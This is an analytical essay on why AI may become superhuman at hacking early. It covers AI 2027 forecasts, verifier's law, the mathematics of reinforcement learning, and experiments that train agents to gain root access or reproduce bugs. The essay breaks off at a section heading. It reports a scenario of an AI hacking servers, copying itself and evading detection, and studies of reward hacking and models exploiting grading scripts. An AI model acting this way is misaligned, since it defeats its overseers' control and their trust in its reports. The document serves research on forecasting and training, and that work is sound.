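# Why cyber offense may be an early domain of superhuman AI capability

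## The claim that hacking comes early, and the argument for it

Cyber offense, or hacking, means gaining access to or control over computer systems without the owner's permission. It includes every step from finding a weakness to reaching a goal inside the network. Many people who study AI risk expect AI systems to surpass the best human hackers before they surpass human experts at other dangerous skills, such as mass persuasion or making biological weapons. Their main reason is that a computer can check within seconds whether a hacking attempt worked, so an AI system can practice millions of times without a person grading its attempts.

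### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) discusses six steps of a standard version, the "cyber kill chain", which researchers at the defense company Lockheed Martin published in 2010. Attackers begin with reconnaissance, in which they pick a target and learn what they can about its staff and machines. During weaponization, they find a flaw in the target's software and prepare code to exploit it. Delivery means getting that code onto the target's system, either through the flaw or by deceiving an employee. The attackers then set up command and control, a line of communication to the code. They pivot from the first machine to others, gaining wider permissions as they go. Only then can they carry out their goal, such as copying secrets, locking files for ransom or shutting down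 machinery. Real attacks are less orderly and rely heavily on people's mistakes. The paper cites a 2019 study by the telecommunications company Verizon, in which over 90 percent of the malicious code detected at the median company had arrived by email.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use. A vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day. An exploit is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what the attacker wants. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate jobs, since many flaws let an attacker crash a program but do nothing more.

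The AI systems discussed here are agents, which are language models (the technology behind chatbots) that act over many steps by running commands and reading the results. Researchers test them partly on capture-the-flag tasks, which people also play in competitions. The organizers hide a string of characters, the flag, inside a deliberately flawed system, and producing the flag proves that the break-in worked. A cyber range is a larger simulated network of many machines where an agent can attempt a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has one range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The two formats can give different impressions of the same model. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)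 reports that testers are moving away from isolated, predictable challenges, which no longer capture how the best systems behave in realistic settings.

### The view from 2020

Machines were finding software flaws on their own before anyone had built an agent of this kind. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems that had to discover, prove and repair vulnerabilities in real time. Ko (2020) recounts in *Cyber Autonomy* that the systems were also able to attack one another as the contest went on.

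Four years later, Buchanan and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that machine learning would not add much for most attackers yet, because ordinary automation, in which people write the rules in advance, already served them well. NotPetya, a Russian attack of 2017, used no machine learning. It combined a common tool for stealing passwords with a known vulnerability and did billions of dollars of damage. The nearest gain they saw was in phishing, or tricking people with false messages, which is closer to persuasion than to breaking software.

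Buchanan and colleagues singled out reinforcement learning, which they thought promised the most over the medium to long term and "could someday be a game-changer". In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent an environment to act in and a reward, which is a number that measures success. The agent learns by trial and error which actions raise that number. For the video game Pong, the reward can simply be the game's score. The agent doesn't need examples of good play, so it can find strategies that no person has tried. Experts had also underestimated the method before. Some thought a computer victory over top players of the board game Go was a decade away, but it came in under two years. Observers predicted five years for the video game StarCraft II, and an AI system reached grandmaster status in eighteen months. Because of this record, Buchanan and colleagues thought it imprudent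 to rule out a usable system for attackers within a few years.

Their reservations apply to the present argument too. A learning system needs a single measurable objective, whereas real operations balance competing aims, such as speed and stealth. Sometimes the objective is a matter of expert judgment. In one of their cases, Chinese hackers broke into networks that held plans for the C-17, an American cargo aircraft, but could not tell which files were important. They sent lists of thousands of files to an aviation expert in Canada, who marked the ones worth copying. Training also requires a realistic simulated network. If building one takes detailed data about the target, the attackers have to break in before they can train, and by then they may no longer need the training.

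### AI 2027 and its dates for hacking

The claim took its current shape in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI models speed up its research until they surpass humans at everything. In late 2025 OpenBrain trains a model named Agent-1, which excels at AI research partly because coding is "an easy domain for procedural feedback", according to a footnote. The training environments that teach Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also make it a good hacker. OpenBrain doesn't have to aim for this, because hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill, which every AI company is paying to develop.

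AI 2027 attached dates to this. In early 2026, the best model would score 85% on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag problems from four professional-level competitions. That would match a top human team on problems that take such a team four hours. By January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection, if it tried. In February 2027 Agent-2 would be "only" a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies could work at once, faster than defenders could respond.

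In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) quantified the trend. Dean's main measure is the "hacking horizon". An AI has a horizon of T if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T, at no greater cost than the team. Multiplying the horizon in hours by five gives person-hours, and dividing those by an eight-hour day gives roughly the number of top hackers whose day's work the AI could do. The forecast for the leading American company was as follows.

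| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Top hackers matched over one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | fewer than 1 |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 3 |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 15 |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 250 |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 100,000 |

The upper and lower halves of this table rest on different evidence. For the period through 2026, Dean fitted a curve to Cybench scores and then discounted them. The hardest Cybench problem took the fastest human team 25 hours, but Dean counted a perfect score as a horizon of only five hours. Dean reasoned that competition problems are well specified and always have a solution, whereas a team facing a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked. Beyond the range of Cybench, the forecast uses no measurements of hacking.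 Dean assumed that hacking skill would rise in step with the speed-up of AI research inside the company, which reaches a factor of 1,000 by December 2027 in the scenario, so a reader who doubts that speed-up has no reason to accept the last rows.

The early results were mixed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by members of the scenario's own team, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It judged AI very strong at hacking as an assistant to humans, but its ability on its own unclear. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic then announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and limited access to a few large technology companies because of the model's capabilities. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, reports that, according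 to Anthropic, the model had discovered thousands of zero-days on its own and gained this ability as a by-product of learning to write code and reason. The tracker counts this as the Agent-2 prediction coming true about a year early, when most of the capability predictions were late.

That match is one person's judgment, and finding flaws is only part of what Agent-2 could supposedly do. Still, hacking ran ahead of schedule while most other capabilities ran behind, as one would expect if the claim that hacking comes early is right.

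### Alexander's three reasons

Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that "AI will scare people with hacking before it scares people with bioterrorism". He gave three reasons: AI was already making especially quick progress at coding, hacking requires no laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and there are more hackers in the world than would-be terrorists.

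Only the first of these concerns how fast the skill develops. The lack of supplies could matter to training, since a model can practice on software without waiting for anything physical, but Alexander seems to have meant the supplies an attacker would need. The number of hackers affects how soon somebody will misuse a model, but not what the model can do. Strictly speaking, Alexander predicted the order in which AI will frighten people, which could differ from the order in which it acquires skills.

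He cared about the order because of its consequences. If AI mastered cyberwarfare, he expected intense pressure on governments to step in. That would be bad for open-source AI, which governments would restrict unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train the models to hack. It would also be bad for people who want to pause AI, because no government would want to fall behind China's automated hackers. He thought the effect on AI companies was ambiguous. They would not be fully nationalized, but they would be in the same category as uranium miners. He thought it would be good for protection against biological weapons, since some regulatory framework might already exist by the time AI could help make them. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues more generally that such sequences deserve study, because early changes affect who holds power and what tools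 people have when later ones arrive.

### The argument in premises

Neither Alexander nor his co-authors set the reasoning out step by step. Written as premises, it goes like this:

1. A skill is easier to train when a computer can check attempts at it automatically, quickly and accurately.
2. A computer can check hacking attempts in this way.
3. Skill that a model gains on checked exercises transfers to real targets.
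4. Persuasion, laboratory science and robotics lack such checks.
5. No other difference between these skills, such as the amount of training data or what models can already do, outweighs this one.

Therefore AI will become superhuman at hacking, meaning better than the best human experts, before it becomes superhuman at persuasion, laboratory science or robotics. To make this a claim about danger, the argument needs one more premise:

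6. Superhuman skill at hacking is dangerous once an AI system has it.

The first premise is a general view about machine learning, which the AI researcher Jason Wei has summarized as "verifier's law", the claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The second premise has support from practitioners. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the security researcher David Brumley argued that hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether many steps of an attack have succeeded. His claim about "many steps" is weaker than the premise, and the aviation expert's list of files illustrates a step whose success a program can't check.

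CSET's worry about simulations applies again to premise 3. A case like Mythos Preview matters most for this premise, because zero-days are by definition flaws in real software that its makers had missed.

*AI 2027* gives some support to Premise 4. In its scenario, "research taste", or skill at choosing good experiments, is slow to train because feedback takes longer and data are scarcer. But by March 2027 in the online edition's scenario, models can judge the quality of work well enough to do the checking themselves, and training then improves them at many tasks that no simple program could score. If that happens early, hacking's head start could be short.

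The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least support. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025 and at the same time offers substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. The scenario attributes that help to the model's wide knowledge and ability to browse the web, not to practice against an automatic check. When the AI Futures Project graded the passage, its verdict was, if anything, firmer on biology than on hacking, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both already moved their models into a higher risk category for biology. This does not refute the conclusion, since helping a person with a weapon is easier than outdoing the best scientists, but it shows that a model can become dangerous in a field by reading about it. Some people have also forecast that persuasion will come first.

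"Early" here means earlier than other dangerous skills. The claim is compatible with computers having beaten the best humans at chess and Go long before any could break into a network unaided, because skill at those games isn't dangerous. It would also be compatible with AI surpassing the best programmers or mathematicians first. Even if every date in Dean's table turned out to be five years too early, hacking could still come before the other dangerous skills.

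## Why tasks with automatic checks are easier to train

Jason Wei published verifier's law in July 2025, in an essay called *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He went further than the first premise requires. The ease of training AI on a task, he wrote, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he meant five properties:

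- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei used "proportional" loosely, since he gave no unit for verifiability and no measurements. He argued that a neural network learns most from many small adjustments, each based on a clear signal. Fast checks allow more adjustments, and accurate checks make each one more useful.

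Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But if researchers mostly build tests they can score, we would see this pattern even if the law were false. Wei remarked that benchmarks without the first four properties "would struggle to become popular". Training experiments in which researchers keep the tasks the same and change only the reward are better evidence.

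### Solving a task and checking a solution

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Wei calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check answers, found that Sudoku was among the tasks where checking brought the largest gains. The effort of solving a Sudoku grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while the effort of checking it grows much more slowly.

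People can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. With an answer key, a computer can grade a competition mathematics problem instantly, and with a good set of test cases it can grade a program. But the answer key exists only for the practice problems. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog essay, argues that without a key, checking an answer to such a problem is almost as hard as solving it. A model trained with answer keys therefore has to apply its skill to problems that nobody can grade for it. When code comes with its own tests, however, the model can check its work on the real task too. The same is often true of breaking into a computer, since the attacker can see whether the attempt worked.

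Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking seems easier partly because people tend to think of problems whose solutions are easy to check. That assumption is least reliable when someone is trying to deceive the checker. An auditor may catch ordinary mistakes quickly but miss a false entry that a fraudster has put where the auditor is least likely to look.

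One reply is that a trainer doesn't have to judge every conceivable attempt. If the verifier can't determine whether a program stops, it can withhold the reward, and the model will learn to write programs that obviously stop. This handles unclear attempts, but the verifier can still accept attempts that only look correct. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such attempts because it strengthens whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. So the first premise requires a verifier that still works after a model has had millions of chances to find its flaws.

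### How the training works

The method behind Wei's law is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the method with its R1 model, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one round of training into four steps. The model receives a problem and makes a group of separate attempts at it, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, r, which is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then calculates each attempt's advantage, A, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

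A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Finally, the program adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a useless step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as a useful one. Training comes to favor the useful steps only over many rounds, because they appear more often in successful attempts.

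This loop runs as fast as the model can produce attempts and the verifier can check them, which is why Wei's list includes speed and scale.

### When every attempt fails

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the chance that a whole group fails as (1 − p)^K, where p is the model's success rate and K is the number of attempts in the group. With 16 attempts, nearly one group in five fails completely at a success rate of 10%, compared with about one in 300 at 30%.

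Training on harder tasks wastes many more attempts. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 124 of every 125 groups of 8 contain no success and are wasted. By contrast, *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83% of groups carry some signal when the success rate is between 20% and 80%. Rad and colleagues derived a formula in which the speed of learning with a perfect verifier is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2), where p is the success rate. A model therefore learns fastest on tasks it solves half the time, and improves about 4,000 times more slowly on a task it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

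*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows that even a perfect check can be little help if a model never succeeds. In one experiment, a model had to enter a three-color passcode. When the code was green-blue-red, the model happened to get it right 60% of the time before training, and training raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was changed to red-red-green, even groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. This kind of training makes no use of a group in which every attempt fails, whereas a person would have crossed off the failed codes and tried the others.

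Easy checking is therefore not sufficient. Wei limits his law to tasks that are "possible to solve", but in practice the limit is narrower, because red-red-green was possible to solve. The problem is worse for agents, whose tasks have many steps and often a single reward at the end. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats finding a first success as the central problem in training agents on hard tasks. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the larger the share of problems on which every attempt failed, the worse the model performed, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of this correlation is expected, since weaker models fail more often anyway.

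Trainers can get around this by starting with easier tasks or by giving partial credit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model on problems at the edge of its ability let it solve more problems within 256 attempts than ordinary training did. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers took programming problems that a model never solved and rewarded it for the share of test cases its program passed. Progress soon stalled with the model solving almost no problems in full, but it solved enough for the researchers to switch to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's attempts succeeded, and then its success rate rose sharply.

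Wei noted that most benchmarks lack continuous reward, his term for partial credit, but that one can average pass-or-fail results over many examples instead. Partial credit seems to matter more than he suggested, because that average is zero on a task where every attempt fails.

A model's first successes in reinforcement learning usually come from what it already knows. Before this stage, it learns to predict huge amounts of text and code, which produces the base model. Models could easily improve more slowly in a field with perfect checks where base models never succeed than in a field with mediocre checks where they succeed a third of the time. The argument about hacking therefore depends on base models having some hacking skill, as well as on automatic checks.

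### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the verifier has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning it accepts 5% of failed attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, the verifier rewards the 50 successes and about 48 of the 950 failures, so only about half of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the same verifier rewards about 50 failures for each success.

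Rad and colleagues show mathematically that random verifier errors slow learning without reversing it, as long as the verifier accepts good attempts more often than bad ones. In the 5% example, a correct method earns a reward every time and a wrong method one time in twenty. The average attempt earns one about one time in ten, so the correct method still does better than average. When the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad attempts shrinks from 1 to 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

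Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from about 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, which the theory doesn't predict.

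Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and deliberately introduced various errors into the verifier. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached about 86%. When the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64%, since the model could collect the reward without improving its arithmetic. When the accepted word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model had learned to write something that looked like Python code and then make up the output. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the verifier without doing what the task's designers wanted. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse completely even when the verifier made very few mistakes at the start,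 so a low error rate measured before training is not much reassurance.

Verifiers in use make many errors, according to Gupta and Joshi. Programs that grade mathematics mostly make the safer error of rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Software tests tend to accept wrong code. On a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks. Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too much, and researchers got some of them to approve a response consisting of a single colon.

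Some of these errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the false positives in real test suites are persistent and specific to particular tasks, unlike random noise. But a model can exploit them only if it comes across them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, faulty tests raised a model's training score by about 8 points and barely changed its accuracy on unseen problems.

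Almost all of this evidence comes from short problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on how verifier errors affect agents on long tasks, which is the case closest to hacking. The nearest evidence is an audit in which 13 leading models exploited flaws in the scripts that graded their work at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

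### Training without an automatic check

If models learned just as well without automatic checks, the first premise would be false. Trainers have tried to replace these checks with rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each response. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this work and describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can grade.

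Training with AI judges works better than one might expect from Wei's law. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions with a range of AI judges. Gemma 4 26B cost an estimated $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. On average, training with Gemma produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. But training sometimes failed, as when the smallest model ended up well below its starting point after training with a very weak judge.

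These results have an obvious weakness because AI models also did the final grading. A model that learns to score well with one AI judge may score well with another without giving better medical advice. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the trained model's creative writing also fooled a stronger judge and won 89.6% of its comparisons on a benchmark.

Experiments that remove outside checks altogether support Wei's claim. In some, a model grades itself, for instance by treating its own most common answer as correct. This can help on small sets of problems. On large sets, every version in one study collapsed by roughly 1,000 training steps, even in the most stable settings. In another study, correct answers to a well-chosen 20% of the problems were enough to prevent the collapse.

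Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when it was trained with random rewards, and 29.1 points with correct ones. Most of its gain therefore didn't depend on the rewards being correct, but this probably isn't true of checked training in general. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards, and the effect largely disappeared on a newer test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete more than half of the test's problems after reading the first 60% of their text, so it may have seen the test before.

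The first premise holds in the sense that a reliable automatic check makes training easier. The stricter claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability is wrong, because a good AI judge can provide much of the benefit of an automatic check, at least for small models and moderately difficult questions. This is more of a problem for the fourth and fifth premises, because it could shrink hacking's lead over fields that have only judges.

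### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about what this training gives a model, even when the verifier is perfect. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it adds no new reasoning and only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models scored higher than their base models with one attempt but lower with hundreds.

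In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students. Training nearly doubled a small model's accuracy on a single attempt, from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. They then let the base model write its own solutions, but replaced about 4% of its tokens (words or parts of words) with the trained model's choices. This recovered 90% of the improvement. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

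Other studies from autumn 2026 found similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training fixed 29 problems that the model had been getting wrong, but the base model could already solve all 29 when given 64 tries. Much longer training did produce a modest gain in reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counted a problem as newly solvable if the base model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. This standard is generous, since a ninth attempt might have worked, but newly solvable problems were still rare.

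There is also evidence that training extends what a model can do. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that, for a trillion-parameter model, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then leveled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after three rounds of training, an agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the agent gained new capabilities, though its developers took the result as a sign that it had. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model was still well behind the trained model at 64 attempts and caught up only at 256.

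The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, and will usually fail all of 128 attempts. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or about 17%. Training that only sharpens steps the model could already do can therefore bring a problem that looked impossible within reach. Wang and colleagues checked this by training models on single operations in invented systems of algebra and then testing them on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on single operations predicted accuracy on the longer problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that it makes no sense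 to ask in general whether such training creates new abilities, because the answer depends on whether the base model has the separate skills and ever combines them successfully.

Sharpening could be enough for hacking, because reliability matters more in attacks with more steps. On a 32-step attack like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of the time, and an agent at 99% would finish about 72% of the time. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the true difference would be smaller. But if the model never gets one of the steps right, making the other 31 more reliable won't help.

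## How success at hacking is checked and used in training

The second premise is that a computer can check hacking attempts automatically, quickly and accurately. No single program can do this for every kind of attack, so for each kind, trainers choose an event that a successful attempt would cause and write a verifier that detects it.

### What a verifier looks for

Success is simplest to check in a capture-the-flag task, where the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. TarantuLabs, a small research project, hides a flag in each of the 100 deliberately flawed web applications in its benchmark, TarantuBench. The verifier only has to compare the agent's answer with the hidden string.

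A trainer can similarly check whether an agent has taken control of a machine. Linux calls its administrator account "root", and the trainer can put a random secret in a file that only root can read. If the secret is new for each attempt, an agent that reports it must have gained root's powers, unless the secret leaked.

An agent that looks for flaws in a program has nothing to steal, so trainers look for a crash. They build the program with a sanitizer, which is extra code that stops the program when it misuses memory and prints the type of error and the functions that were running. A crash proves that the program has a bug, but the agent may have been looking for a different one. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source software, therefore runs each input on two versions of the program. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, state the rule formally.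 If b⁻ is the version before the patch, b⁺ the version after it and x the agent's input, then

V(x) = 1 if x crashes b⁻ and does not crash b⁺, and 0 otherwise.

Against the five properties in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the checks do roughly as follows.

| Check | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden string | Yes | Compare two strings | Easy | Low, unless the string leaks | No |
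| Administrator access | Yes | Compare two strings | Needs a fresh machine for each attempt | Very low | No |
| Crash with a sanitizer | Yes, but only that some bug exists | Run the program once | Easy | High if the task concerns one particular bug | No |
| Crash before the patch but not after | Mostly | Run the program twice | Needs both versions | Moderate | No |

Checks that demonstrate an effect, such as stolen data, can be very accurate. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which measures how coding agents introduce vulnerabilities into software, runs an exploit against the finished application. Its developers repeated 100 of the reported successes by hand and confirmed all of them, so probably fewer than about 3% of reported successes are false. Crash checks are noisier because they have to identify a cause. All four kinds of check lack Wei's fifth property because they only pass or fail an attempt.

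### Administrator access as a reward

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) used the root check to train Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. The agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and has 20 rounds to become root, where a round is one response from the model and the commands in it. A program generated the practice machines by planting one of ten types of weakness in each, such as a reused password or careless file permissions, and randomizing the details. The researchers tested the model on 12 other machines and kept the programs, passwords and file locations that mattered in the test out of the practice machines.

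In the first stage of training, a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted the practice machines, and Qwen3 4B learned to imitate 2,000 of its successful attempts. This is supervised fine-tuning, which uses the verifier only to discard failed attempts. In the second stage, Qwen3 4B practiced on its own with reinforcement learning. It received +1 for reaching root and −1 for failing. A bonus of up to 0.1 for quick success and a penalty of 0.05 for malformed commands adjusted the score, but never enough for a failure to outscore a success.

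The success rate over ten attempts at each test machine rose from 40.8% to 79.2% after imitation and to 93.3% after reinforcement learning. The computing for both stages cost about $121. Without this training, the much larger Qwen3 14B reached 51.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time. In an earlier study on the same machines, a professional tester with seven years of experience succeeded on about 75% of them, though with different tools and only about five minutes per machine.

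Imitation produced most of the gain, but reinforcement learning then removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. The last eight failures were all on one machine, whose weakness involved Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. Normann and colleagues had deliberately left this type of weakness out of the practice machines. The trained model succeeded there in 2 of 10 attempts, whereas Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the training, succeeded in all 10. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it already knows.

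Even with a correct verifier, the model could learn bad strategies. Normann and colleagues tried four versions of the reward, and under all four, success on unfamiliar practice machines eventually fell while success on the training machines stayed high. The largest drop, from 90% to 75%, came with a bonus for using few rounds. Models trained with that bonus often tried familiar attacks in the first round, before looking for evidence that they would work. The root check couldn't detect this because every success it rewarded was real. The researchers also saw a case for rewarding partial progress, but they had no reliable way to check it across different types of weakness.

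### Known bugs as practice material

Trainers can also use flaws in real software, rather than planted ones, by drawing on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on generated inputs and records the crashes. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese electronics company's latest models, reports that this source supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed bugs, more than any other kind of security task offers. The agent receives the source code, a working copy of the program and a description of one bug, and has to write an input that triggers the bug.

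Security tasks made up 4% of the reinforcement learning for these models, which made about 25,000 attempts at tasks of all kinds in each training step. Over the 30 steps that Xiaomi charts, this comes to roughly 30,000 hacking attempts, far short of the millions that fast checks would allow. The attempts themselves are slow, averaging between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens across all kinds of task. When testing agents, Yang and colleagues allow an hour for each bug. Wei's second property covers only the time needed to check a solution, so judging by it alone would overstate how quickly a model can practice hacking.

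A smaller experiment shows the effect of the training more clearly, because Xiaomi changed much else between versions of its large models. Qwen3.5-9B scored 5.7 on an internal test of bug reproduction. It scored 31.3 after learning to imitate a larger MiMo model on many kinds of task, and then 47.0 after reinforcement learning on about 1,000 bugs. The training and test bugs were of the same kind, so the result doesn't show how well the skill transfers to other kinds of task.

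The same experiment included other skills, which allows a rough test of the first premise. Reinforcement learning added 15.7 points in bug reproduction, 8.3 in software engineering, 8.4 in knowledge work and 8.4 in web design. The last two relied on judgments of quality instead of strict rules. Bug reproduction gained the most points, but it also started from the lowest score and had the most room to improve. Training closed 23% of the gap between the starting score and 100 in bug reproduction, 17% in software engineering, 22% in knowledge work and 23% in web design. This is weak evidence because the tests differ in difficulty, but it doesn't suggest that strict checks made the training more effective.

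Yang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, by imitation alone. They had GLM 5.2 attempt known bugs, then trained Qwen on the attempts that passed verification. With an hour per task, Qwen's CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. GLM scored 43.3% under the same conditions. It scored 46.5% in 15 minutes when it followed a written guide to vulnerability analysis, as it had when producing the training examples. Qwen may have overtaken GLM partly because it trained only on verified successes. However, CyberGym takes its bugs from two collections that Yang and colleagues also used for training, so Qwen had trained on similar bugs.

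Trainers can also create exercises in large numbers. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues used language models to set up capture-the-flag environments automatically, and over 98% of the environments worked when people checked them (*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, 2025). Brumley reports supplying some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month, built from bugs his system finds in open-source software (*Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Many of these bugs are new, so a model can't have memorized published solutions to them.

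### A training run that failed

TarantuBench has a simple and reliable verifier, but its creator spent a week trying to train a model on it without improving the model's results. *How NOT to Train an Offensive Security AI Agent* (2026), the creator's own account, describes the attempts. The creator started with reinforcement learning, but was unsure whether the program implemented it correctly and switched to training the model to imitate successful solutions. According to TarantuLabs, the original model, Qwen 2.5 14B, solved 3 of 19 test tasks and the final trained model solved 2, a difference that could be chance.

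The TarantuBench creator concluded that the experiment had failed but the idea might still work, and blamed training data that were badly prepared and covered too few tasks, writing that "450 solves on 2 labs is not abundance." Scripts that contained only the solution also made poor examples, because they left out how an agent would discover it. Normann and colleagues had 200 successful attempts for each of ten types of weakness, including the teacher model's full reasoning. They found that a teacher model that could see the hidden solution produced a worse student, which scored 65.2% instead of 73.2% on unfamiliar practice machines. Both projects had a clear check for success, so the quality and variety of the examples probably mattered more than the verifier did.

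### When the crash comes from the wrong bug

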